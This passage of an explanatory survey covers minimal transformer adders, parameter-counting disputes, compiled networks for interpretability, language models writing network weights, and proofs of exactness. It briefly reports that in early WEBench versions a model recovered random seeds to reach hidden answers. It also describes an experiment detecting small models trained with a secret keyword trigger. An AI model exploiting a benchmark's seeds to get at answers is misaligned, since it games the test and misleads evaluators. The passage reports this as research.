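**Decoding the answer.** If the result is v, the final weights give each candidate digit j a score proportional to 2jv − j². This equals v² − (j − v)², so it is largest for the j closest to v. For v = 7, the digits 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48. The correct digit still scores highest if the error in v is less than one half. Several AdderBoard entries use this method, called "parabolic" decoding.

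To add 58 and 67, the network first computes 8 + 7 = 15 and writes 5. Because 15 is greater than 5, it carries a 1, computes 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, and writes 2. The sum without the carry, 5 + 6 = 11, is greater than 2, so the network carries another 1 and writes 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Read in the usual order, the digits give 125.

### Adding with a running total, and why it needs 64-bit numbers

An entrant called alexlitz led the hand-coded table in February 2026 with 36 parameters. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the method, which is different. The network converts both inputs into one total and then outputs the answer's digits from that total in the normal order, left to right, without ever computing a carry.

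To do so, it has to multiply each digit by its power of ten. A position method called ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. With a slope of ln 10, the weight on a token falls by a factor of ten with each step away from it. One head attends only to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign, which are 11 positions apart, so the scale resets with each number and falls by a factor of ten per digit.

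Normal softmax would distort these powers of ten by forcing the shares to sum to 1, so the network uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator. This change alone isn't enough, since a token with a score of 0 would get a share of 1/2, and a token one step further away would get 1/11 instead of 1/20, a tenth of 1/2. Subtracting 30 from every score makes each term tiny compared with the added 1, so the shares follow the powers of ten almost perfectly.

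Gated units in the first layer multiply each digit by its scale. In the second layer, an attention head gives every position the same score and so averages the products. This average is the total divided by the number of positions, so the network divides the candidate digits by the same number before comparing them. Digits of the answer count as negative, so the total is always the amount that remains to be written. An 8 and a 7 in the units column add 15 to the total.

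The example in alexlitz's account is 7,650,676,663 + 149,460,439 = 7,800,137,102. Once the network has written 0 and 7, the remainder is 800,137,102, and the next digit counts hundreds of millions. The network compares the remainder, about 8.0014 in those units, with each candidate digit plus one half. The remainder is 0.4986 from 8.5 and 0.5014 from 7.5, so the network writes 8. Adding one half to each candidate makes the closest one correct even when the remainder is 8.99. At the last digit, the remainder is exactly 2, which is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5, so the tie has to go to the higher digit. One way to ensure this is to add half a unit to the total.

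This method fails in 32-bit arithmetic. Written with eleven digits, the sums 9,999,999,999 and 10,000,000,000 have different first digits, but 32-bit numbers of this size are 1,024 apart, so both sums round to the same number. With 64-bit numbers the gap is about 0.000002. The school method avoids the problem because its sums never exceed 19. Only two entries in the April 2026 table, with 33 and 36 parameters, are marked as using 64-bit numbers, and both build their scales with ALiBi.

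Alexlitz doubts that training could find the 36-parameter solution, because its very large scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

### The records and the disputes over counting

By April 2026, the hand-coded record was 10 parameters and the best trained network in the table had 62. Smaller networks of both kinds exist. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a 57-parameter network, trained in March, that passed the whole AdderBoard test. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported in October that an AI research agent had built a five-parameter adder that also passed. The paper lists the earlier best as 10 parameters under strict rules and 6 under disputed ones.

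The trained network is small partly because it reuses weights. It places the ten digits at equal distances on an arc of a circle, so three numbers describe all ten, and it uses one small matrix for three different jobs. Making training succeed reliably was also difficult. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev and Claude began with many examples that contain them and gradually reduced their share. An earlier version with 74 parameters then succeeded from all three random starts, whereas a similar network had previously succeeded from about one in ten. They also report that the 57-parameter network uses the digits it has already written to pass carries on, as N8python's hand-set weights do.

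Zarechnev and Claude call 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor" and conclude that training requires 1.43 times as many parameters as setting weights by hand. But a hand-set network that works doesn't prove that one with fewer parameters would fail. The ten-parameter entry raised the ratio to 5.7 and the five-parameter entry to 11.4, if the counts are comparable at all.

AdderBoard's parameter counts depend on its counting rules. It counts each distinct number once, however often the network uses it, and doesn't count fixed position encodings. Several of the smallest entries depend on a rotary encoding with a period of 19 positions, and the 19 isn't counted. The slope of ln 10 in the 36-parameter network isn't counted either, although alexlitz concedes that it arguably should be. That network has 95 parameters if every nonzero entry is counted, and 36 if connections that only copy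 a number are left out. With further changes to the design and the rules, alexlitz reduces the count to about 22 and then about 12. The program file *TinyAdder* includes a version with nine parameters, described there as pushing the rules.

People also disagree about whether to count zeros as parameters. In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, a Hacker News forum discussion, ks2048 (2026) pointed out that the 36-parameter network has a 14-by-5 table of numbers for its tokens, and that one could count all 70. Alexlitz replied that most of them are zero and that 14 would be enough. N8python's count of 343 follows the strictest convention and includes 176 zeros. The investment firm Paradigm runs a second contest on the same task with tighter rules. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, frozen weights and most stored constants also count. Even there, a constant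 written directly into the program could escape the count.

A parameter count is a poor measure of a network's complexity because it depends on what is built into the architecture, and because a single 64-bit number can hold as much information as two 32-bit ones. The hand-coded entries are better evidence for the simpler claim that a very small transformer can represent ten-digit addition.

### 10,010 tests among 10²⁰ pairs

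AdderBoard tests each network on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, such as the largest values and the longest carries, and requires 99% accuracy. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, too many to check. If a network gets all 10,000 random pairs right, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of all pairs, which still allows up to 30 million billion failures.

The tests can easily miss rare faults. For example, an adder might lose a carry whenever it has to pass through five consecutive columns that each sum to 9. A carry starts in 45% of columns and 10% of columns sum to 9, so this fault would affect about one random pair in 44,000. The adder would have an 80% chance of passing all the random tests. The ten edge cases would probably catch this fault because they include the longest carries, but they can't catch every rare fault.

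In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove that ruling out errors in a transformer by testing examples can take exponentially many tests. Adding one attention head and six entries per position to any transformer of a certain type gives an architecture that can express many faulty copies of the original. Each copy is wrong only when a chosen set of input bits has one particular pattern. A single test can expose only one copy, so ruling them all out takes at least 2^t tests for t chosen bits. In their experiments, some transformers trained to recognise correct sums made no mistakes in extensive checks but still failed on a larger test set.

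The theorem applies to someone who sees only inputs and outputs. With hand-set weights, a person can also reason from the weights, and a proof based on them can cover all 10²⁰ pairs at once.

The set of valid inputs matters here too, because AdderBoard covers only numbers of up to ten digits. A participant in ks2048's discussion reported that a trained network with 311 parameters output 96,913,456,789 when given an eleven-digit number in the sum 12,345,678,900 + 1.

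### Compiled networks as test cases

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, but they usually can't check their conclusions because nobody knows the true one. A compiled network implements a known program, so researchers can check their conclusions against it. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly for this purpose, and Conmy and colleagues soon used it to evaluate a method that automatically finds the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour.

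A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a variable in a network's internal numbers. In the program for counting x, a probe for is_x would succeed on the input, before the network has computed is_x, because the entry for the token x contains the same information. A researcher who saw this in a trained network might conclude that the first layers had computed the variable. In the compiled network, the researcher could catch this mistake because the layer that computes is_x is known.

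Researchers can also use hand-written parts to test an explanation of a trained network. Nanda and colleagues replaced components of a transformer trained on modular addition with idealised versions, and in some cases the transformer's performance improved. Lindner and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the explanation and suggest that compiled components could make such replacements easier.

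The main objection is that compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Tracr reserves separate entries for each variable through all the layers, whereas trained networks seem to store many variables in overlapping combinations of entries. A tool might therefore succeed on a compiled network only because the variables are kept separate. Lindner and colleagues accept this and treat such tests as a minimum requirement, since a tool that passes may still fail on a trained model.

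To make the networks more realistic, they also froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to compress the list of numbers at each position. The program for counting x worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. With 8, the network dropped the unneeded entries for a, b and c, kept the important variables mostly separate, and let the entries for position overlap, much as researchers believe trained networks do.

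When the network for a sorting program was compressed in the same way, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compressed network apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled network used a separate entry for each possible position. The program no longer accurately described how the compressed network worked, so it could not serve as the correct answer in a test.

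In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers to reproduce the internal steps of known programs. During training, they copied an internal result from one input into the computation for another, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would. The weights come from gradient descent and look more natural than compiled ones. However, the match with the program is learned, so it is only as reliable as the checks on it, whereas a compiled network matches its program by construction.

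## Having a language model write the weights

Tracr turns programs into weights by a fixed procedure, but someone has to write the program first. In November 2026, four MIT researchers reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) that a general-purpose language model could do both jobs from a description of the task. They named the method weight-space programming. The language model works out what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and reads or changes the weights accordingly, without training the network. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with the older fast weight programmers, in which one network learns by gradient descent to output the weights of another.

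Follow-up studies published within weeks found that language models set weights very reliably when a task comes with an exact rule, but much less reliably when the right answer depends on data the model hasn't seen.

### A network that plays Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version on a 10-by-10 grid. The network receives 600 zeros and ones that mark the positions of six kinds of object. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of six actions, for a total of 20,486 weights, including the constant that each unit adds.

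OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the game's rules and source code and wrote all the weights in a single reply. It could not run code, play the game or test a draft. The resulting network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. The researchers trained another network of the same shape for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. That network scored 25.

That baseline was probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a tuned PPO network that scored about 679 points on the same game, though possibly with a different scoring method. Astra's networks scored lower than the networks trained for 500 million steps on two other games, with 53 against 89 on Seaquest and 53 against 55 on Asterix.

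Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra might be recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, neither of which exists anywhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while one written for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the altered versions.

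The original network has only 815 nonzero weights and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into this layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units switch fully on or off, like the conditions in a computer program.

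No simple formula gives the best move in every position of Breakout, so this network isn't exact in the way an adder is. Its rule is only a good strategy that ignores the bricks. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a Python program instead of weights, the program scored 696. A network can still match its own rule exactly, even if that rule isn't the best one.

### Translating the network back into code

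To find out whether the network contains such a rule, Goworek and colleagues gave its weights to two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The models also received the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, the network and both programs each averaged 502.9 points. The two models worked separately but described the same design, which matched Astra's notes from when it wrote the weights. In a second test, the models received no information about the game but still inferred that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid and produced programs that matched the network.

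Agreement in 49,189 states doesn't prove agreement in every state, but the large weights make an undetected difference less likely. The programs match Astra's network even on boards that can't occur in a game, because the decision units always switch fully on or off. A network that Opus 5.5 wrote follows a similar plan with smaller decision weights, 3 and −3, and a set of rules describes it exactly only on boards that can occur.

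Networks that play badly can be just as readable. The same two models translated a network that scored 14 and another that scored 1 into programs that reproduced every move tested, including the mistakes.

### Why Goworek and colleagues call it compiling

Goworek and colleagues conclude that the language models first devise a strategy that they could write as a program, then translate it into weights. One piece of evidence is that models learned to write good programs for Breakout before they could write good networks for the game.

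| Model | Released | Score of its Python program | Average score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

The program scores and Opus 5's network score each come from a single attempt. Opus 5.5's network score of 112 is an average over three attempts. One produced a network that scored 336, and the other two counted as zero because the model reached its output limit before writing any weights.

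The table also compares the networks with ordinary code. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, had objected that the original experiment by Takehi and colleagues never tested the same strategy in that form. In the replication, every model's program beat its networks. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares writing weights to writing machine code directly, which is an impressive trick but rarely the best way to make a program.

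The weights also look compiled. In Astra's and Opus 5.5's networks, 4% and 6% of the weights are nonzero, and the median sizes of those weights are 10 and 30. Nearly all of a PPO network's weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found the same pattern in 21 transformers that another group's language models had written for language tasks. In those transformers, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

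Lehmann also tested written networks on unpublished games. They handled new levels better than networks of the same design trained on the levels that the writers had seen, because the source code contains rules that those levels never use. But further training did not improve the written networks, and a single PPO update destroyed most of one network's success.

If the models are compiling programs, they should do worse on a task for which nobody knows a short program. Goworek and colleagues tested this by having Astra write a classifier for 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any of the images. Its three networks recognised 56%, 47% and 46% of the test images, where guessing would give about 10%. They were good at 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

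A very simple method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, scored 82%. Training the same architecture on 60,000 images gave 97%, which shows that much better weights exist. Astra's weights captured roughly what digits look like, and the first layer detected features such as strokes, bars and loops. But the weights lacked the detailed information about real handwriting that both other methods took from the data.

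### The WEBench results

*WEBench*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, tests this difference on a larger scale. It has 210 tasks in 56 families, covering ten operations that include constructing, repairing, merging and reading networks. Most families are ladders, in which each step makes the task harder in one way, such as by tightening the size limit. The networks are small, with at most about 2.4 million parameters, so that their size can't be the reason for a failure.

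Astra could write and run Python programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train anything or run a network more than 50 times per problem. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani checked that the files did not leak the answers, that guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, and that a fixed set of simple methods failed. These checks were necessary because, in early versions, Astra recovered the random seed used to make some of the networks in 15 of 25 attempts, which gave it a way to find hidden answers. The researchers excluded those results and rebuilt the tasks.

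Astra solved 1,218 of the 1,461 scored problems, or 83%. Its results depended heavily on what determined the right answer:

| What determines the answer | All operations | Construction only |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the specification alone | 448 of 448 | 85 of 85 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | No such tasks |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra does not see | 514 of 742 | 19 of 41 |

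The 83% total is somewhat generous, because the researchers counted a wrong answer as a failure only if they could show that a permitted method solves that problem. Counting another 149 wrong answers would lower the total to 76%.

In one family of construction tasks with an exact rule, Astra had to write a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, to imitate a state machine reading a string of bits. The network had to output 1 for strings that the machine accepts and 0 for all others, with an error below 0.0000001. All 25 networks passed tests that covered every possible string, up to 65,536 per network. Astra usually submitted its network without running it, after calculating an upper bound on the rounding error for all inputs. In one case this bound was about a third of the permitted error, and the largest measured error was about 2,000 times smaller than the bound.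 Apart from rounding, these networks express their rules exactly.

### Reading counters with the Chinese remainder theorem

In another family, exact reasoning can replace running the network. Each recurrent network contains a set of counters, and the task is to find how many steps each of its four outputs takes to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion steps, but one permitted run covers only 1,024.

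The basic part is a clock made of two ReLU units, r and p. At each step, they change as follows:

new r = ReLU(r + 1 − P·p)

new p = ReLU(r + 3 − P − P·p)

Here P is a whole number of at least 2. The claim is that r counts from 0 to P − 1 and starts again, and that p is 1 when r is P − 1 and 0 otherwise. There are only three cases to check:

- If r is below P − 2 and p is 0, then r increases by 1. The sum for the new p is at most 0, so p stays at 0.
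- If r is P − 2 and p is 0, then r becomes P − 1 and p becomes ReLU(1) = 1.
- If r is P − 1 and p is 1, then r becomes ReLU(0) = 0. The new p is ReLU(2 − P), which is also 0.

Each case leads to another on the list, so the clock runs forever. If P = 3 and r starts at 1, r cycles through 1, 2, 0, and p pulses at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on. The period P is visible in the weights, but the benchmark hides it by shuffling the units and multiplying each one by a positive constant. This rescaling doesn't change what a ReLU network computes if the connected weights change to match, so Astra rescaled the units until all the weights were whole numbers again.

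Other units detect when two clocks pulse at the same step. Suppose one clock pulses at steps a, a + m, a + 2m and so on, and the other at b, b + n, b + 2n and so on. They pulse together when a + im = b + jn for some whole numbers i and j, or equivalently when

a − b = jn − im.

Let d be the greatest common divisor of m and n. It divides the right-hand side, so the clocks can meet only if d also divides a − b. If it does, Bézout's identity guarantees that suitable i and j exist, and adding multiples of n to i and of m to j makes both positive. The time between any two meetings is a multiple of both m and n, so the clocks meet exactly once in every interval whose length is the least common multiple of m and n. This is the two-clock case of the Chinese remainder theorem.

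For example, let one clock pulse at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and another at 3, 9, 15 and so on. The periods are 4 and 6, so d is 2. Because 2 divides 1 − 3, the difference between their first steps, the clocks meet every 12 steps, at 9, 21, 33 and so on. If the second clock started at step 2 instead, the difference would be −1, which 2 does not divide. The detector would then never fire, but we could only learn from running the network that it had not fired yet.

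In one of the benchmark's networks, two clocks have periods of 152 and 428, whose least common multiple is 16,264. Each meeting advances a counter that sends on one pulse for every 488 it receives. Three more counters follow, which divide by 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

Astra solved all 20 problems in this family without running any network. The same arithmetic worked in three related families, where the task was to build such networks, shrink them, or make them run faster.

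### Failures on learned weights

Astra failed 243 times on the benchmark, and 241 of those failures involved trained weights. The other two were in a family of problems where it had to write a photo classifier from the class names alone. It failed none of the 478 problems whose weights a program had constructed.

In one family of failures, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a trained classifier of 20 cat and dog breeds so that it recognised ten pairs of similar breeds instead of single breeds. In all ten attempts, Astra gave each pair the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and none passed.

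Suppose a photo produces the features 2 and 1, and the two breeds have weights of (3, 0) and (0, 2). The first breed scores 6 and the second scores 2. Averaging the weights gives a score of only 4, so an unrelated pair could win with a score of 5. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (3, 2) and a score of 8. Because the features are never negative, this score is never lower than either breed's score.

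The larger-weight rule passed on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added a sentence to the task saying that the features are never negative, Astra found the rule on its own and also passed on eight. The rule is still only an approximation, because the ideal score for a pair is the larger of the two breeds' scores, which is 6 here, and a single weighted sum cannot in general compute a maximum.

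This family and its variants make up 34 of the 41 construction problems that depend on unseen data, and the classifiers written from names make up the other seven. The comparison with the perfect 85 is therefore between quite different tasks, rather than the same task with and without data. It is also hard to tell whether learned weights or unseen data cause the failures. When the weights were learned, Astra failed 31% of the time if the answer depended on unseen data and only 6% of the time if it didn't.

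Later models may overcome this difficulty. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave other models 30 problems from ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. Astra had solved 13 of the problems, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. On the 15 that used unseen photographs, the number solved rose from 1 to 14. Choosing Astra's worst results exaggerates the improvement, since some were probably due to bad luck, but the later successes show that these problems can be solved.

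In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found a similar division on a smaller benchmark. Language models could write working control policies from blank weights, but they often caused damage elsewhere when they tried to repair or compress a large model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a written controller that steers a real tractor.

### Disputes over tools, single runs and the input layer

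Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, argues that the original post blurs together different kinds of experiment. Some gave Astra only the raw numbers, while others let it write Python programs and run the network. This objection doesn't affect the Breakout result, for which Astra did neither. It matters more for a 1.5-million-weight network that plays Go on a small board, which Astra wrote with Python. Maier reports that this network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size when Astra had no test runs, and 70% to 79% when it had 50.

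The experiment that drew the most attention also relied on tools. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The work took 80 Python runs and about 20 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours, according to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026). The edit was a useful repair but involved no exact rule. It mostly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, which happened in 93% of its answers before the edit and 33% after.

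Maier also objected that each game had only one written network. The Turing Institute's three runs largely resolve this for Breakout, although the score of 307 shows that results vary. For Seaquest, the runs support the objection, because they averaged 26 points and the original network had scored 53. Maier gives Takehi and colleagues credit for publishing complete logs, which let others check the results.

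The most serious dispute is about reading trained networks. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could tell from a network's weights alone which game it had learned. Goedecke pointed out that the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that three lines of Python turn the first layer's weights into a picture of the board. In Breakout, the paddle appears as a line along the bottom.

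Goworek and colleagues tested this objection with three games of their own. Astra mostly worked out where things were but not what the actions did. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a shooting game, Astra worked out in one of three attempts that "up" and "down" fire shots, reasoning that an agent confined to one row must use those actions for something else.

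The same model recovered the whole rule from the written Breakout network, and in WEBench it read counters whose units had been shuffled and rescaled. So the objection applies much less to networks constructed from a rule than to trained networks.

Trained language models are harder still. Goworek and colleagues trained small ones to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared, then asked Astra to tell which of two models had been altered by reading the weights, without running any code. Astra never found the keyword, but it picked the altered model in all 10 attempts when the altered examples were present from the start of training, and in 7 of 10 when they came at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing.

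## Proving that the weights express the rule

A network can pass thousands of tests, as AdderBoard's entries do, and still be wrong on some input. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured this risk by altering single weights in exact networks. Testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that broke exactness.

A proof covers every valid input. For the simplest modules, such as addition with weights 1 and 1, the proof can just write out the formula and simplify it until it matches the rule. Proofs for ReLU networks usually have to check cases separately, because a ReLU unit follows one formula for positive numbers and another for negative ones. If the inputs can have any length, the proof also needs induction, which shows that each correct step leads to another.

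### A column adder

The following network adds one column of a long sum. It receives two digits, a and b, and a carry c of 0 or 1 from the column to the right:

s = a + b + c

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

digit = s − 10 × carry

N8python's transformer uses the same formula for its digits. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, but the outputs depend only on s, which is a whole number from 0 to 19. These 20 values fall into two groups:

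- If s is 9 or less, both ReLU terms are 0. The carry is 0 and the digit is s.
- If s is 10 or more, the carry is (s − 9) − (s − 10) = 1. The digit is s − 10, which lies between 0 and 9.

In every case the digit is a whole number from 0 to 9, the carry is 0 or 1, and s = 10 × carry + digit. The school method requires this of each column, so the network is correct on all 200 inputs. A computer could check them all quickly, but the argument also shows why the weights work. The two-unit comparison of whole numbers described earlier computes the carry by testing whether s is greater than 9.

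The proof relies on s being a whole number. At s = 9.5, the carry is 0.5 and the digit is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, neither of which is valid. As s rises from 9 to 10, the digit falls continuously from 9 to 0. The network therefore expresses the rule when its inputs are digits and carries, but not for all real numbers.

### Extending the proof to any length

To add long numbers, we apply the adder to each column from right to left, starting with a carry of 0. The claim to prove is that after k columns, the last k digits of the two numbers add up to

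(the k digits written so far) + 10^k × (the current carry).

Before the first column, both sides are 0. Suppose the claim holds after k columns. The next column adds (a + b) × 10^k to the sum. Together with the current carry, that makes s × 10^k. By the case check, this equals digit × 10^k + carry × 10^(k+1), so the claim also holds after k + 1 columns. It therefore holds for any number of columns, and writing the last carry in front completes the answer.

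For 58 + 67, the first column gives 8 + 7 = 5 + 10 × 1. The second gives 58 + 67 = 25 + 100 × 1, so the answer is 125.

The induction also requires every carry to be a valid input for the next column. The case check guarantees this, because the carry is always exactly 0 or 1.

### Reducing a huge number of cases

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used similar arguments on 15 small networks whose weights a Claude model had written. They proved 12 of them exact on a stated set of inputs, each in about a minute or less. The table shows how few cases they had to check for some of these proofs.

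| Network | Valid inputs | Cases checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 327,680 | All of them | 4.5 s |
| Routing of internet addresses | 4.3 billion | About 1 million patterns | 23 s |
| Luhn checksum for card numbers | 10¹⁶ | 145 totals | 0.1 s |
| Shortest paths | Graphs of any size | 17 million pairs of numbers | 2 s |
| Distances in a maze | Grids of any size | 80 neighbourhoods | Under 1 s |

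The Luhn checksum detects mistyped card numbers. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9 to a total, and a number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. The network's hidden units depend only on this total, which lies between 0 and 144. Checking the network's output for each of these 145 totals therefore shows whether it is correct for all 10¹⁶ card numbers.

The shortest-path network stores a "closeness" for each point of a graph, equal to 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far. At each step, a point's new closeness is the largest of its current closeness and the values found by subtracting the length of each connection from the closeness of the neighbour it leads to. The researchers checked this update for every pair of whole numbers that can occur, then used induction to extend the result to all graphs.

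The proof also shows where the network fails. Closeness cannot fall below 0, so the network returns 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. Along a path with connections of length 5, the first wrong answer should come at the 820th connection, where the distance is 4,100. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but a run on this longer path confirmed the prediction.

One of the 12 networks, which computes the day of the week, needed a correction first. The language model had recalled one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. A proof can catch such an error only if the specification is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network for an outdated tax schedule would also pass its check.

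### Why the running program needs its own proof

The proof for the column adder assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in a limited number of bits. The common 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Software libraries and chips add terms in different orders, so the same weights can give different results on different machines.

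Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition that removes this problem. If all the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each of the network's sums add up to at most 2²⁴, then every intermediate result is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of addition. The condition also covers short binary fractions such as ¼, after rescaling.

The largest such total in the column adder occurs when it computes the digit as s − 10·ReLU(s − 9) + 10·ReLU(s − 10). At s = 19, the terms have sizes 19, 100 and 90, which add up to 209. The adder is therefore exact in 32-bit arithmetic, and even in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents whole numbers exactly up to 256.

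The shortest-path network meets the condition in 32-bit arithmetic but fails it in 16-bit arithmetic at the first connection. Its first subtraction might be 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, and 16-bit formats cannot represent odd numbers of that size. Some chips multiply matrices in shorter formats even when the program stores its numbers in 32 bits, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Overflow occurs when a result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The eml formula for exp(exp(x)) is correct for every real x, but at x = 5 its value is about 10⁶⁴. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the program returns infinity.

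Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights as less precise numbers. A 4-bit format has at most 16 different values. That is enough for the weights −1, 0 and 1, but rounding a trained network's weights to so few values can change its outputs.

Some hand-set weights, such as 0.01, have no exact binary form, so the proof has to bound the total rounding error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the output of a network that reads Roman numerals is always within 0.0088 of the correct number. The final step rounds to the nearest whole number, so any error below 0.5 does not change the result.

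### Margins

Many networks choose the answer with the highest score. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. If numerical errors change each score by at most τ, the correct answer's score can fall by τ while a wrong answer's score rises by τ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2τ. A margin greater than 2τ therefore guarantees that the network still chooses the correct answer. This argument doesn't depend on the exact scores, so it applies to trained networks as well as hand-set ones.

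The margin has to be large enough on every valid input. In the basic version of Chiang and Cholak's transformer for PARITY, the margin shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. So although the proof over real numbers covers strings of any length, the margin argument at a fixed precision covers them only up to some length.

Errors can also build up from step to step. Suppose the column adder gets its digits from an image reader whose errors add 0.01 to every column sum. In a column that should sum to 9, the carry is 0.01 instead of 0. The digit is 8.91, which still rounds to 9, so testing columns one at a time would not reveal the error. But the faulty carry adds to the next column's error. If several columns in a row should sum to 9, the actual sums are 9.01, 9.02, 9.03 and so on. The sixth digit is then 8.46, which rounds to 8. Rounding each carry to 0 or 1 before it enters the next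 column prevents this buildup.

### Sketchpad

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, published in October 2026, combines a case check, induction and margins to prove that a trained model with 0.8 billion parameters is exact on long arithmetic. The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B with a small set of additional trained weights. At each step, it sees a picture, called a view, of three worksheet cells. It returns the result for that step, such as a digit and a carry, and in most operations it also chooses the next step.

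For addition, the three cells hold the carry and the two digits of a column. The carry can be blank or 1, and each digit can be blank or 0 to 9, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. These are the 200 cases of the column adder and 42 more with blank digits. Subtraction also has 242 views, multiplication has 1,553, and another 409 help with division and square roots, for a total of 2,446.

Division is harder to break into small views, because each digit of the quotient depends on the whole divisor. Sketchpad uses a method from Knuth's textbook that estimates the digit from the leading digits alone. The estimate is never too low, and it is at most 2 too high if the divisor's first digit is 5 or more. If the first digit is smaller, Sketchpad first multiplies both numbers by a suitable factor. To compute 4,100 ÷ 59, the model starts by dividing 410 by 59. It estimates the digit as 41 ÷ 5, rounded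 down to 8. But 8 × 59 is 472, so subtracting it from 410 ends with a borrow, which shows that 8 is too high. The model then tries 7, which is also too high because 7 × 59 is 413, and so lowers the digit to 6.

The original Qwen model got 12 of the 2,446 views right. Training penalised margins below 4 and repeated the views whose margins were below 2. It could stop once every margin was at least 3, and took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

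Mohsenvand then checked every view on the device that would run the model, a laptop using 16-bit numbers in a web browser. All 2,446 views passed, and the check took 3.5 minutes. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry, so every view would still pass if each score changed by less than 1.51. Checking on the actual device matters because quantisation can change the scores by much more than this. In an earlier version of the model, a 4-bit format changed some margins from +9.4 to −8.9.

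Mohsenvand proved in Lean that if the surrounding code presents only the 2,446 listed views, and the model is right on all of them, then every run is exact, for numbers of any length. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the one for the column adder. Small errors do not build up, because each output is a definite symbol and the next step starts from a clean picture of that symbol.

The finished system solved all 420 problems in two sets of tests, including sums of up to 1,000 digits. Given the proof, these tests are most useful for checking the surrounding code. The system's main drawback is that it is slow. Each step takes about 0.1 seconds on a laptop, and dividing two small numbers to ten decimal places took a median of 7 seconds.

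### When steps can read earlier steps

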